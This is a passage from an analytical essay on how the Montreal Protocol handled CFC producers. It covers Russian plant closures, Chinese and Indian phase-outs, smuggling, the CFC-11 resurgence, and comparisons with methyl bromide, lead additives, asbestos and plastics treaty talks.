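This arrangement depends on there being few companies. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of failing to close, independently of the others. The chance that all of them close is then 87% for seven companies, 47% for 37, and about 0.2% for 300. A donor facing 300 companies would have to pay each one separately and give up the pressure they could put on one another.

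The inspectors could test whether the vapour pressure in a storage tank matched its supposed contents, look for carbon tetrachloride and hydrogen fluoride in rail cars, trace equipment that the company claimed to have moved to another process, and interview purchasing and shipping staff. The plan called for a year of checks after closure, then four more years of monitoring by the World Bank. Donors could afford to monitor each factory this closely because there were only seven.

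Russian production stopped at the end of 2000, five years after the treaty's deadline for industrial countries, and the companies had dismantled or disabled their capacity by mid-2001. edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances* reports a payment of $17.3 million after the closures, 70% of the planned $24.7 million. The whole scheme, including administration, cost $26.2 million.

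Russian CFC output, weighted by its effect on ozone, doubled just before production ended, from 14,196 tonnes in 1998 to 28,975 in 2000. The government had planned to build up stocks for equipment that would still need CFCs, which may explain much of the increase. Current output was also one of the criteria for dividing the compensation, so companies had a reason to produce more before the terms were settled. Either way, the prospect of closure seems to have brought some production forward.

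The same programme also paid Russian companies to switch from CFCs to alternatives, so it allows a rare comparison between dealing with producers and with users. The figures below come from the World Bank's completion report, and the costs per kilogram are calculated from them.

| | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or projects | 7 | 36 |
| Grant money | $26.2 million (all donors) | $40.3 million (Global Environment Facility) |
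| Yearly production or use ended | 28,975 tonnes | about 9,000 tonnes |
| Cost per kilogram | $0.90 | about $4.50 |

Using the lower 1998 output instead would raise the producers' figure to about $1.85, still less than half the users' figure. The users also contributed $24.3 million of their own money, and their projects went wrong more often. The programme carried out 31 of the 50 projects it approved for its last stage, and one maker of medical sprays accepted new equipment but kept using CFCs.

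The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of paying producers, because the money given to users also bought working factories that made spray cans and refrigerators without CFCs. Shutting the seven plants was cheap partly because their customers were already leaving. Even so, it cost much less to keep a given quantity of CFCs off the market by dealing with seven companies than by dealing with their customers.

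### Thirty-seven factories in China

China doesn't fit the picture of a handful of firms. The World Bank's *China Closes Ozone Depleting Chemical Plants* (2007) describes a ceremony on 1 July 2007 at which China shut five of its last six CFC and halon plants. The authorities had already closed 31 others. So there had been at least 37 factories in a country whose CFC output peaked at 55,000 tonnes in 1998, or fewer than 1,500 tonnes of CFCs per factory. The five American companies had averaged nearly 66,000 tonnes each in 1986. (Some of the Chinese factories made only halons, and American companies had more than one plant, so the real gap between factories was smaller.)

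The money for developing countries came from the Multilateral Fund. According to *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), the fund's governing committee has seven members from industrial countries and seven from developing ones, and the fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, meaning costs that a country would not otherwise have had. In 1999 the committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end CFC production, in yearly instalments that depended on each country keeping to a falling limit.

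| Country | Producers | Payments agreed | End of CFC production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 companies | $24.7 million | December 2000 |
| China | At least 37 factories, including halon plants | $150 million for CFCs | July 2007, except about 550 tonnes a year for inhalers |
| India | 4 companies | $82 million | August 2008 |

China's price was about $2.70 per kilogram of its peak yearly output, three times what the donors paid in Russia. China's larger number of factories may explain part of the gap, but the legal position probably mattered more. Russia was already past its deadline, while China could legally have kept making CFCs until 2010, so Chinese producers were giving up years of sales.

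India had only four CFC makers, which accounted for 16% of world production in 1998, according to Trellis' *CFC Manufacturers in India Increase Efforts to Save Ozone Layer*. The country phased out production gradually, and the World Bank's *India* (2001) lists annual production quotas and an independent audit among the programme's elements. Auditing a quota is harder than confirming that a plant has been dismantled, because a working plant can make slightly more than it is allowed.

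China ended nearly all its legal production two and a half years early, although it had far more factories than Russia or India. Its government was able to close them and had a reason to, because each instalment depended on the results. Having few producers evidently wasn't necessary for closing an industry, but it did allow the all-or-nothing contract in Russia and kept the inspectors' work manageable.

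In all three countries, though, enforcement mostly meant paying producers to close. Knowing which companies to pay was at least as useful as knowing which to punish, the advantage usually claimed for having few producers. But a company that knows foreign donors will pay for its closure can ask for more money.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

None of this helped much against traders. The treaty gave developing countries extra time, so CFCs remained legal to make and sell in much of the world after industrial countries had stopped. Industrial countries could also keep making a limited quantity for export to developing countries, where some of their companies had set up joint ventures. DeSombre points out that a customs officer who found a cylinder of CFCs therefore couldn't assume it was illegal.

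Rising prices made smuggling profitable. The United States began taxing CFCs in 1990 at $1.37 a pound, and by 1995 the rate was $5.35, or about $11.80 a kilogram. In the 1980s the chemical had sold for less than $2. A smuggler who bought ten tonnes abroad at $2 a kilogram and sold them in the United States at $10 would have made $80,000 before freight and bribes. An importer who paid the tax would have owed $118,000 on the same shipment and lost money at that price.

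Demand for smuggled CFCs came mainly from car owners. About 90% of American cars had air conditioning, and converting an older unit to a substitute cost between $200 and $800. A garage could refill the old unit with smuggled CFCs for less and still make a good profit. Large industrial users mostly avoided smuggled CFCs because they feared the tax authorities and because seized CFCs often contained impurities that might ruin expensive equipment.

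Much of the illegal supply seems to have come from Russia, while some came overland from Mexico, where CFCs were cheap to make, and Canada, where taxes were low. Smugglers often declared that a shipment was passing through a port on its way to a country where it was legal, then never sent it on. They also labeled new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs were legal to use and inspectors can't tell the two apart with a simple inspection.

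Russia's own export figures for 1997, printed in the World Bank's 1999 document, show how such a route could appear in official records. Russia exported 3,954 tonnes. Former Soviet states took 42%, and developing countries bought 13% directly. The remaining 45%, nearly 1,800 tonnes, went to members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with documents stating that the buyers would re-export it to developing countries. Some of it may well have gone there. But DeSombre describes smugglers using this kind of shipment, and the seven producers could have reported every tonne truthfully even if buyers diverted some of it.

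Estimates of the total amount smuggled are poor. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to drugs in the value of smuggled goods. Industry sources suggested in the mid-1990s that up to 20% of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market. They had a reason to estimate high, since smuggled CFCs took sales from the makers of substitutes. As a sign of the damage, DeSombre also points out that the amount of one of the two main CFCs in the air had not declined during the 1990s and the amount of the other had increased. But old refrigerators and foams were still leaking legally made CFCs, so these measurements don't show how much was due to smuggling.

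In 1997 the parties agreed to license imports and exports. A licence gives customs officers a document to compare with the cargo, and lets the exporting and importing governments compare their records of what was shipped. This makes false transit papers riskier to use, but does little to stop someone hiding a cylinder in a car boot. By September 1999 only 24 of the treaty's 170 parties had ratified the amendment that contained the system, so it can't have done much in the decade when smuggling was worst. The Russian plants closed about a year later, and the cars that needed CFCs were wearing out, so it is hard to say how much licensing contributed to the later decline in smuggling.

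The small number of producers was irrelevant to most of this smuggling, because a smuggler needs only one producer willing to sell and many buyers who don't ask questions. Closing the Russian plants probably did more than policing garages would have, which supports controlling production, but the smuggling continued for as long as anyone anywhere could legally make CFCs.

### CFC-11 comes back

By 2010 legal CFC production was close to zero everywhere, and the treaty's reports showed almost none after that. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

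Their evidence came from air samples taken at remote stations. Nobody can measure the world's emissions directly, but scientists can calculate them from how fast the amount in the air changes. As a simplified example, suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by 48,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have replaced the other 52,000. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes the next year, emissions must have risen to 70,000.

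Montzka and his colleagues found that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The least certain part of the calculation is the rate of destruction, which varies as winds carry more or less CFC-11 up to where sunlight can break it apart. In the example, if the stratosphere destroyed only 94,000 tonnes in the second year, emissions would have risen to 64,000 tonnes instead of 70,000. The researchers thought that, because of effects like this, the true increase might be as little as half their main estimate. They didn't think wind could explain all of the apparent increase, because the gap between CFC-11 levels in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, as it would if there were a new source in the north.

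Old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the rise either. Emissions from products made before the phase-out should fall gradually as the products age and owners scrap them, except during a burst of demolition.

The parties responded that November in UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, expressing "serious concern" and asking the treaty's scientific and technical panels to investigate. In 2019 Matthew Rigby, of the University of Bristol, and his colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measurements from two stations, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, where CFC-11 levels spike whenever the wind brings polluted air from the mainland. They ran weather models backwards to estimate where the air had been and how much CFC-11 it had picked up. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012,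 and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

According to UNEP's record of a presentation to the parties, this was 40–60% of the global rise. The source of the rest is unknown. The network has no stations close enough to large parts of the world to detect their emissions, so finding no other source is only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, describes "massive illegal use" of CFC-11 in China's polyurethane foam industry (EIA, 2021). Its investigators spoke to foam companies in 2018, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using the chemical, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. But China's environment ministry, which inspected more than a thousand foam companies that year, reported illegal CFC-11 at only about ten. It also said the unlicensed plants it had closed were too small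 to explain what the scientists had measured.

Both accounts could be partly right. Small plants can add up, and companies that have heard about an inspection can hide their drums. But the quantities involved must have been considerable, because foam holds on to most of the CFC-11 that goes into it. If foam makers lost a quarter of the chemical during manufacture, for example, an extra 7,000 tonnes of emissions a year would mean that they were using about 28,000 tonnes. That is half of what China's whole legal CFC industry made in 1998. (The share lost in manufacture is uncertain, and leaks from foam already in buildings would lower the figure somewhat.)

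Measurements at the remote stations showed that CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, from 2018 to 2019. That brought them to about 52,000 tonnes a year, much the same as before the increase began. Data from Gosan and Hateruma showed that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. The same two stations had recorded unexpectedly high emissions from the region of two related chemicals: carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and CFC-12, which plants can make alongside it. Emissions of both declined a year or two before those of CFC-11, as expected if production stopped first and foam factories then used up their stocks.

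Chinese enforcement is the most likely explanation for the fall in emissions, because the fall came so soon after the discovery. But as EIA noted in 2021, nobody knows exactly how much CFC the plants had made or how much of it remains in insulation, where it will keep leaking for decades.

### What the hidden plants say about concentration

SESMAD, an academic database that codes environmental agreements by their features, records that "No producer has broken with the Protocol agreement," referring to the major industrial producers. That may be true of DuPont and its peers, but it is much less reassuring after the CFC-11 case, because a list of large companies leaves out anyone who starts production illegally. In 2013 the CFC-11 industry was, on paper, as concentrated as it had ever been, with practically no legal producers.

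The second part of the enforcement claim, that a newcomer could hardly start up unnoticed, was true for a while because few companies in 1987 had the engineers and equipment needed to make CFC-11. Over the following decades, dozens of Chinese factories learned to make CFCs, and engineers keep that knowledge after a factory closes. C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (2015) notes that companies can easily build or expand plants for newer refrigerants in developing countries. CFC-11 is simpler to make than most of those refrigerants.

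Closing the legal industry may have made illegal production easier to hide. A company with a production permit has a reason to report illegal producers, because they take its customers. After 2010, no company in China had legal CFC-11 sales to protect. Companies that sold substitutes and foam makers that bought them were losing business because of illegal CFC-11, but they were more scattered than the permitted producers had been and may not have known why a competitor's prices were so low.

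It took about six years for anyone to report the new emissions, and another year to find where many of them came from. Air measurements revealed what the treaty's production reports were supposed to show. Having few legal producers did not help the discovery, except perhaps that the extra CFC-11 was easier to recognise as illegal when almost no production was being reported.

Enforcement then moved to a place where the industry was still concentrated. Making a tonne of CFC-11 takes about 1.12 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 0.15 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride:

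CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl.

A hidden industry making 28,000 tonnes a year would need over 31,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, which small workshops can't readily make themselves. In China, it is mostly an unavoidable by-product of large plants that make other chlorinated chemicals, such as chloroform. The treaty limits carbon tetrachloride too, but doesn't count any that factories convert into other chemicals, so a large legal trade continues.

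China had about sixteen of these plants. The environment ministry sent supervisors to them and required continuous monitoring of how much carbon tetrachloride they made, sold and destroyed. Negotiators had followed the same logic in 1987 when they regulated CFC makers instead of refrigerator factories, but China applied it one step further up the supply chain. Unlike illegal CFC-11 workshops, the plants were large and licensed and could not be moved overnight.

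It has the same weakness. The ministry can see a sale to a legal buyer, but must still check that the buyer turns the carbon tetrachloride into what it claims. Makers of some newer refrigerants also use carbon tetrachloride, so there will be more buyers to check as production of those refrigerants grows. The method also works only in countries that apply it. After a March 2019 symposium on the emissions, the parties adopted a decision in which they noted a review of how the treaty monitors and verifies compliance and recalled their earlier request that governments report illegal trade, according to UNEP. Both the monitoring and the reporting still depend on governments looking for offences at home and admitting to them.

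The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment confirmed that CFC-11 emissions had declined after 2018. The next assessment is due by the end of 2026. Small government offices in developing countries do much of the checking, with support from the Multilateral Fund, which supported 143 of them by 2012. In a 2026 briefing for the 48th meeting of the parties' working group, EIA complained that this support made up only 5% of the money the Fund had approved, and that the funding scenarios before the parties did not increase it, although the offices had taken on much more work.

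## Have other concentrated industries been controlled as easily?

Having few producers is not enough to make a harmful product easy to control. Methyl bromide took much longer to control than CFCs, even though fewer companies made it and governments handled it under the same treaty, with procedures they had already tried out on CFCs. Leaded petrol and asbestos, two older products that also came from few producers, have lasted longer still.

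### Who made methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers put into soil before planting to kill weeds, insects and fungi. Shippers also use it to fumigate grain and other cargo. Some of it escapes, and its bromine destroys ozone about 40 times as fast as chlorine does. When governments added methyl bromide to the Montreal Protocol in 1992, scientists put its ozone-depletion potential at 0.7, compared with 1 for CFC-11.

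*Bromine*, Lyday's US Geological Survey review of the 1995 market, reports that three companies made about 75% of the world's bromine. They were Great Lakes Chemical and Albemarle in the United States and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. The French company Elf Atochem led in western Europe, and five Japanese companies shared another 10%.

Methyl bromide was a more concentrated industry than CFCs, as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Three firms with a combined share of 75% add at least 3 × 25², or 1,875, to the index, and the Japanese firms add at least 20, for a total of about 1,900 or more. The shares assumed earlier for the world's CFC makers give an index of 1,100 to 1,290. The methyl bromide industry was also small, with American output worth only about $64 million in 1990.

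### Producers with nothing else to sell

American officials began much as they had with CFCs. The Clean Air Act required them to phase out any chemical with an ozone-depletion potential above 0.2, so American farmers stood to lose methyl bromide whatever other countries did. In 1992 the United States proposed that industrial countries stop using it by 2000. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) reports that France and Israel, both home to large producers, opposed any international limit. The parties agreed only to a freeze from 1995.

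The prospect of strict American rules led DuPont to support international rules in 1986, partly because it could sell the substitutes. The methyl bromide makers faced a similar prospect but fought the ban. They argued that it would only move production to countries where the chemical was still legal, and a spokesperson for their trade group said publicly that alternatives were neither widely used nor effective.

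Unlike the CFC producers, the methyl bromide producers made no alternatives to their product. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the treaty's expert committee on methyl bromide, said they therefore had no business interest in the alternatives. Some of these weren't chemicals. A strawberry nursery can raise plants in trays of clean substrate, for instance, and a bromine company earns nothing from that. Methyl iodide looked promising as a fumigant, but Lyday reports that its safety studies could take five years and cost up to $60 million. That was nearly as much as the whole American industry's yearly sales of methyl bromide.

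The producers' attitude affected the technical advice that governments received. The treaty's organisers kept CFC makers off their expert panels in 1989 for fear of obstruction, but were pleasantly surprised after letting them join later. The methyl bromide committee included producers from the start, and its leaders met the obstruction they had once expected from the CFC industry. Producers and many users fought to make the committee's 1994 report say that there were no alternatives. A year later, most members thought a 50% cut by 2001 was feasible, while some thought the industry could stop altogether by then and others thought it could cut only a few percent.

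The phase-out schedule was fairly fast on paper. At the end of 1995 the parties agreed to end production by 2010, and in 1997 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 2005, with a 70% cut by 2003. Developing countries had until 2015.

### Six hundred strawberry growers

The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, nearly 40% of the world total. About half went to two crops in two states, tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. So use was concentrated too, though by crop and state rather than in a few companies. Gareau (2008), in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance*, quotes Roger Wasson of the California Strawberry Commission, who told the parties in 2004 that his industry had 600 growers and couldn't change so quickly without serious harm.

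California law requires the 600 strawberry growers to fund the commission. Olson thought a group that large would struggle to pay for a lobby without this kind of compulsion. CFC users also included trade bodies and some very large companies, but many of them could switch to something else at a tolerable cost. The growers believed they couldn't, or not without losing customers to competitors. China overtook the United States as a supplier of strawberries to Japan in 2003, and its farms used very little methyl bromide.

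The growers also faced an American ban in 2001, four years before European farmers would have to stop. After the 1997 agreement, the government postponed the ban to 2005 to match the treaty.

### "Critical" and "essential"

The 2005 deadline included an exemption for critical uses, which the United States had sought for its farmers over European objections. Countries had exemptions for CFCs too, but only for "essential" uses, such as medical inhalers, that were necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society. The test for methyl bromide was easier to pass. As EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* sets it out, a use qualifies if the government asking for the exemption determines two things:

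- losing methyl bromide for that use would cause "a significant market disruption"; and
- the user has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and local conditions.

A strawberry shortage could easily disrupt the strawberry market, though it would hardly stop society from functioning. Estimates of the disruption depended on the method. Economists at the University of California, Davis, funded by the strawberry commission, estimated how a ban would affect California growers and how much business they would lose to other regions. Other economists asked what it would cost society as a whole. Suppose a ban adds $50 million to growers' costs and they recover $40 million through higher prices. The growers lose $10 million, and 300 million consumers pay about 13 cents more each. A government can call this a trivial cost or a serious disruption,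 depending on whose loss it counts. If foreign strawberries keep the price from rising, the growers bear the whole $50 million. In a 2005 analysis quoted by Gareau, Norman found that the final burden on growers would be only a fraction of the estimate in the American application.

For 2005, the year production was supposed to end, industrial countries sent in over 140 requests for exemptions. The figures come from *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), a report by the treaty's expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The last row uses the final exemption for that year.

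| Year | Requested by industrial countries (tonnes) | Approved (tonnes) | Approved for the United States (tonnes) | American share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 9,553 | 60% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 5,356 | 77% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 2,055 | 88% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 442 | 91% |
| 2017 | 38 | 35 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 0 | 0% |

The American exemption for 2005 was 37% of the country's 1991 baseline. In the two years before the deadline, the treaty had limited industrial countries to 30%, so the United States was allowed to use more after the phase-out date than before it. American companies produced or imported 7,613 tonnes for critical uses in 2005, or about 30% of the baseline, so the deadline in effect brought no cut in new supply.

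American growers used 7,170 tonnes in 2005, a quarter less than the parties had approved. American companies also held 12,994 tonnes in stock in 2004, more than the 10,754 tonnes their government requested for the following year. The rules allow an exemption only where existing stocks can't meet the need. The panel points out that the stocks belong to private companies, which may be holding them for other customers or for uses the treaty doesn't limit. Even so, these figures make it hard to believe that growers were in danger of running out.

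The parties had accepted the large American request after a confrontation in Nairobi in November 2003. Gareau describes this as a threat to leave the treaty, but the closing statement he quotes is vaguer. In it, the American delegate warned that a refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition" that supported international agreements at home. Delegates could reasonably have heard this as a threat, and no government made a similar statement on behalf of its CFC producers after 1987.

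### Did methyl bromide really fail?

Gareau concludes that the CFC phase-out was a best case, because the largest producers and the governments behind them could expect to gain from it. He thought later phase-outs were unlikely, or would be slow at best, without clear economic gains for the United States.

The record since then supports calling the phase-out slow. The last American exemption was for 2016, and the parties have approved very little since. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists a single critical-use exemption for 2025, 2.85 tonnes for a Canadian strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. According to UNEP, Canada committed to making no request for 2026. By the 2015 deadline, users in developing countries had replaced 91.5% of the uses the treaty limits. The Multilateral Fund and other donors largely funded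 these replacements. So the treaty eventually got rid of most methyl bromide in farming. Industrial countries ended ordinary CFC production nine years after CFCs entered the treaty, and the United States gave up critical uses of methyl bromide 24 years after that chemical entered it.

The treaty has never limited the use of methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods for quarantine or before shipment. Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, half of what the parties approved for critical uses in 2005.

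Profit wasn't the only difference between CFCs and methyl bromide, the two chemicals Gareau compares. He writes that the relevant conditions were the same for both, but scientists were less sure about methyl bromide. Oceans release it naturally and soil bacteria destroy it, and in 1997 the expert committee lowered its estimated ozone-depletion potential from 0.7 to 0.4. Farmers also can't simply copy a method that works in another climate or soil, whereas a refrigerator maker in Ohio can use much the same compressor as one in Japan. Edward Parson, whose history of the treaty supplies much of Gareau's evidence, doubted that DuPont accepted the treaty to raise its profits.

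These differences probably explain some of the delay, but the methyl bromide case is still evidence that having few producers isn't enough. By 1998 the expert committee thought alternatives existed for 95% of uses, yet the three companies that made most of the methyl bromide had done little to help anyone adopt them.

### Halons, where few producers and speed went together

Industrial countries stopped making halons, the fire-extinguisher chemicals, at the end of 1993, two years before CFCs. Only three American companies, DuPont, Great Lakes and ICI Americas, had been making them. The nature of the product explains the speed better than the small number of producers does, although halons look like the best evidence that concentration helped.

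Most halon stays in its cylinders for years, and much of the rest used to escape in tests, training and accidental discharges. For example, a country with 10,000 tonnes in cylinders might need 100 tonnes a year to put out real fires. It could go without new production for decades if it stopped the unnecessary releases and recovered halon from buildings that no longer needed it. Gareau, following Parson, gives this as the reason production could end well before companies had commercial substitutes for every use. At first the expert committee on halons could not agree on a full phase-out and favoured a 60% cut, even though it was dealing with the same few producers.

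### One factory's worth of lead

Tetraethyl lead stops petrol from igniting too early in an engine. It is poisonous, and exhaust from cars that burned it damaged children's brains. In 1924 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it. In the 1970s four American companies made lead additives, and Associated Octel, a British firm owned by oil companies, supplied much of the rest of the world.

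In rich countries, car makers were powerful opponents of leaded petrol. Most new American cars from 1975 had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so car makers needed unleaded petrol to be sold everywhere. The United States finally banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Elsewhere, refineries would have had to buy new equipment to make petrol of the same quality without lead, and many governments owned the refineries.

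The industry became more concentrated as markets closed and additive makers dropped out, until Octel was almost the only one left. Britain ended general sales of leaded petrol in 2000 but let Octel's main plant, at Ellesmere Port in north-west England, keep exporting. In 2010 the company, by then called Innospec, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021.

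Having a single producer made control easy for one government, but only if that government wanted it. Britain could probably have cut off most of the remaining supply of the additive years earlier by closing one plant. No global treaty required it to, and most of the benefit would have gone to drivers in other countries. Another producer might also have started making the additive, since the chemistry is old and well known.

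### Asbestos and the power to say no

Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil mine nearly all the world's asbestos, and Russia alone mines about half. All of it is now chrysotile, or white asbestos, which goes mostly into cement roofing and pipes. It causes cancer, and dozens of countries have banned it.

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, lists hazardous chemicals but doesn't ban them. An exporter of a listed chemical has to respect the importing country's decision on whether to accept it. The convention's scientific committee recommended listing chrysotile, and the member governments first considered this in 2006. They have considered it at successive meetings since, most recently in 2025, and a few governments have objected every time. Those objections are enough to block the listing because the convention requires consensus to add a substance. The other types of asbestos are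 on the list, but hardly anyone was still mining them.

Canada used to object because its mines in Quebec were still exporting, but in 2012 it announced that it would stop. Canada's decision resembled DuPont's break with the other CFC producers in 1986, but it didn't change the outcome because Russia, Kazakhstan and others went on objecting. The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote, whereas under a consensus rule a single producing country can block a decision even if all the others agree.

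Asbestos miners have had no reason to accept controls, because other companies make the replacements, which are other fibres, plastics and steel sheet. Roofing manufacturers in importing countries, especially India, have lobbied alongside the miners.

### The plastics talks

Campaigners for a plastics treaty sometimes point out how few companies make most plastic. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity, estimated in 2021 that twenty companies made the polymers in 55% of the world's single-use plastic waste. The CFC industry was much more concentrated. Twenty equal firms with 55% between them would add only about 150 points to the concentration index, and the biggest plastics firm, ExxonMobil, had a share of around 5%. Plastics are therefore little evidence of what happens when an industry has very few producers, though they do show what happens to upstream control when producing states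 dislike it.

Governments agreed in 2022 to negotiate a plastics treaty within about two years. According to Blick's *Le futur traité sur le plastique indigne les scientifiques*, a Swiss press report, most of the 185 countries in the talks want binding limits on plastic production, which could triple by 2060. A smaller group of mainly oil-producing states, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, wants the treaty to deal with waste. The United States also opposed the draft discussed in Geneva in August 2025, when the talks ended without agreement.

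Delegation heads met informally in Bangkok for four days at the end of September 2026, as Anews' *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty* (2026) reports, with formal talks to follow in March 2027. The chair, Julio Cordano, thinks a deal is possible then, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). It may not be a deal about production. In Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns*, a campaigner from the Environmental Investigation Agency complained that negotiators had weakened, bracketed or removed every provision on the scale of production. (Brackets mark wording that governments haven't agreed.)

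A newer version of the chair's text goes further and excludes the production of plastic polymers from the treaty. *A Gut Punch*, a statement from the campaign group Ocean Conservancy at the beginning of December 2026, quotes the relevant sentence. Some words in it are in brackets, but the exclusion isn't. The text is informal, and governments could still change it. If they keep the exclusion, they will have given up the upstream control that worked for CFCs.

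### Six products compared

| Product | Main producers | Did they gain from the replacement? | Users | Could producing states block a decision? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Five or six large, about twenty in all | The largest did | Some trade bodies, many scattered small buyers | Only a bloc with about a third of world consumption could stop the treaty taking effect | Ordinary production in industrial countries ended by 1996 |
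| Halons | Three in the United States | Some did | Organised, and able to live off existing stocks | As for CFCs | Production in industrial countries ended by 1994 |
| Methyl bromide | Three, with about 75% | No | Well-organised growers | No veto, but the United States won large exemptions | Due to end in 2005; last critical-use exemption for 2025 |
| Lead additives | About five, later almost one | No | Refiners reluctant, car makers in favour of unleaded | No global treaty to block | Use in road vehicles ended in 2021 |
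| Chrysotile asbestos | A few mining companies in four countries | No | Roofing makers lobbying with the miners | Yes, any one of them | Still not listed in 2025 |
| Plastics | Twenty with about half of single-use polymers | Mostly not | Very varied, with strong trade bodies | Yes, while the talks depend on consensus | No treaty by late 2026 |

A single clear failure is enough to refute the claim that any industry as concentrated as the CFC makers would have reached an agreement as readily. Methyl bromide comes closest to a fair test, because the treaty and most of the governments were the same. Governments did eventually control it, but that took 24 years. If that counts as a success, the claim no longer explains why the CFC phase-out went so well. Asbestos is a failure even by that standard.

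It is much harder to say what made the difference. The table suggests control comes quickly when producers have something else to sell or users can manage without new supplies, and slowly when neither is true. This agrees with the theory, under which a few producers can push effectively for or against control. But I wouldn't put much weight on the table alone.

The comparison covers three yes-or-no features besides the number of producers, which gives eight possible combinations for only six products. The features also tend to occur together. The makers of methyl bromide, asbestos and plastics had little to gain from replacements, and their governments could also block or weaken a decision, so either fact could explain the delay. Lead additives are the only slow case with no treaty for a government to block, but the lack of a treaty may itself explain why they lasted so long.

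The outcomes also differ. A company has to change far more to stop producing a chemical than to respect an importer's wishes. Hindsight makes it easier to say who gained. DuPont's plan looked risky in 1986, and if the substitutes had failed, a historian might well have counted the CFC makers among the losers. The choice of products to compare is biased too, because people write histories of the industries that resisted controls and tend to forget those that accepted them quietly.

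Companies that made two of these products allow a somewhat closer comparison. Great Lakes made both halons and methyl bromide. It developed a replacement for halons in fire-protection systems but had none for methyl bromide. *Great Lakes Chemical Corporation*, a profile by the campaign group CorpWatch, lists the company as a member of three methyl bromide industry groups, including the one whose spokesperson dismissed the alternatives. One would expect this if the prospect of selling a replacement affects a company's position on controls. Atochem fits that explanation less well. It made both CFCs and methyl bromide, and it opposed the CFC treaty until the negotiations ended in 1987, although it later invested in CFC substitutes.

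## Could the ozone treaty have worked with many producers?

The methyl bromide case shows that having few producers isn't enough. It doesn't show whether the ozone treaty needed them, and nobody can rerun 1987 with a different industry. The argument that it did need them rests on three premises:

1. Governments couldn't have regulated CFC users directly, because there were too many.
2. Governments couldn't have reached an agreement that covered many producers, or policed one.
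3. Nothing else, such as a tax, consumer pressure or cheaper technology, would have cut CFC use far enough.

The treaty could have succeeded with many producers unless all three claims are true. The answer depends heavily on what counts as "far enough". Industrial countries ended ordinary CFC production by 1996, and it is easier to imagine many producers carrying out a slower or less complete phase-out than that one.

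The premise about users is too strong. The 1978 American ban on most CFC spray cans regulated one use, and it worked for that use. EPA chose not to regulate the other uses one by one because of cost and paperwork. Donors later dealt with large numbers of users. According to DeSombre, the Multilateral Fund had approved nearly 3,000 projects by early 1999 and expected them to end the use of more than 119,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals a year, weighted by effect on ozone, or about 40 tonnes a project. Dealing with users this way was possible but slow, and only about a third of the reduction had happened by then.

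Even if that had been impossible, governments could have limited production and imports instead, which would still be practical with 200 producers.

### Users who changed without the producers

American spray-can makers gave up CFCs before their government required it. At a press conference in 1974, Molina and Rowland called for a ban and for a boycott of CFC hairsprays, deodorants and household pesticides. Boycotts and local bans followed in Oregon, Berkeley and Ann Arbor, legislators in a dozen states introduced bills, and New York required warning labels. After Johnson Wax dropped CFCs in 1975, Gillette and others did the same and advertised against competitors that hadn't. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies imposed their ban in 1978.

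World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by more than a quarter between 1974 and 1982, although no treaty limited it and the producers were campaigning against controls. The recession of the early 1980s probably accounts for some of the fall. The low price of the alternatives helped a great deal. They were so much cheaper than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry switched to them on its own initiative, with its government's support.

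Scattered buyers stopped using CFCs for one purpose without the producers' consent, but growth in other uses had brought world production almost back to its peak by 1987.

European spray-can makers followed in the late 1980s. CFC producers offered them HCFC-22, which would have needed only small changes to the filling process. According to Falkner, Johnson Wax and Talbec instead chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised their cans as "ozone friendly". Other firms then felt unable to defend HCFCs, and the industry moved to hydrocarbons such as butane. Converting the filling plants cost more at first, but the propellant itself was cheaper. The chemical companies lost the whole market, and European governments went into the 1990 London talks willing to consider tighter limits than before.

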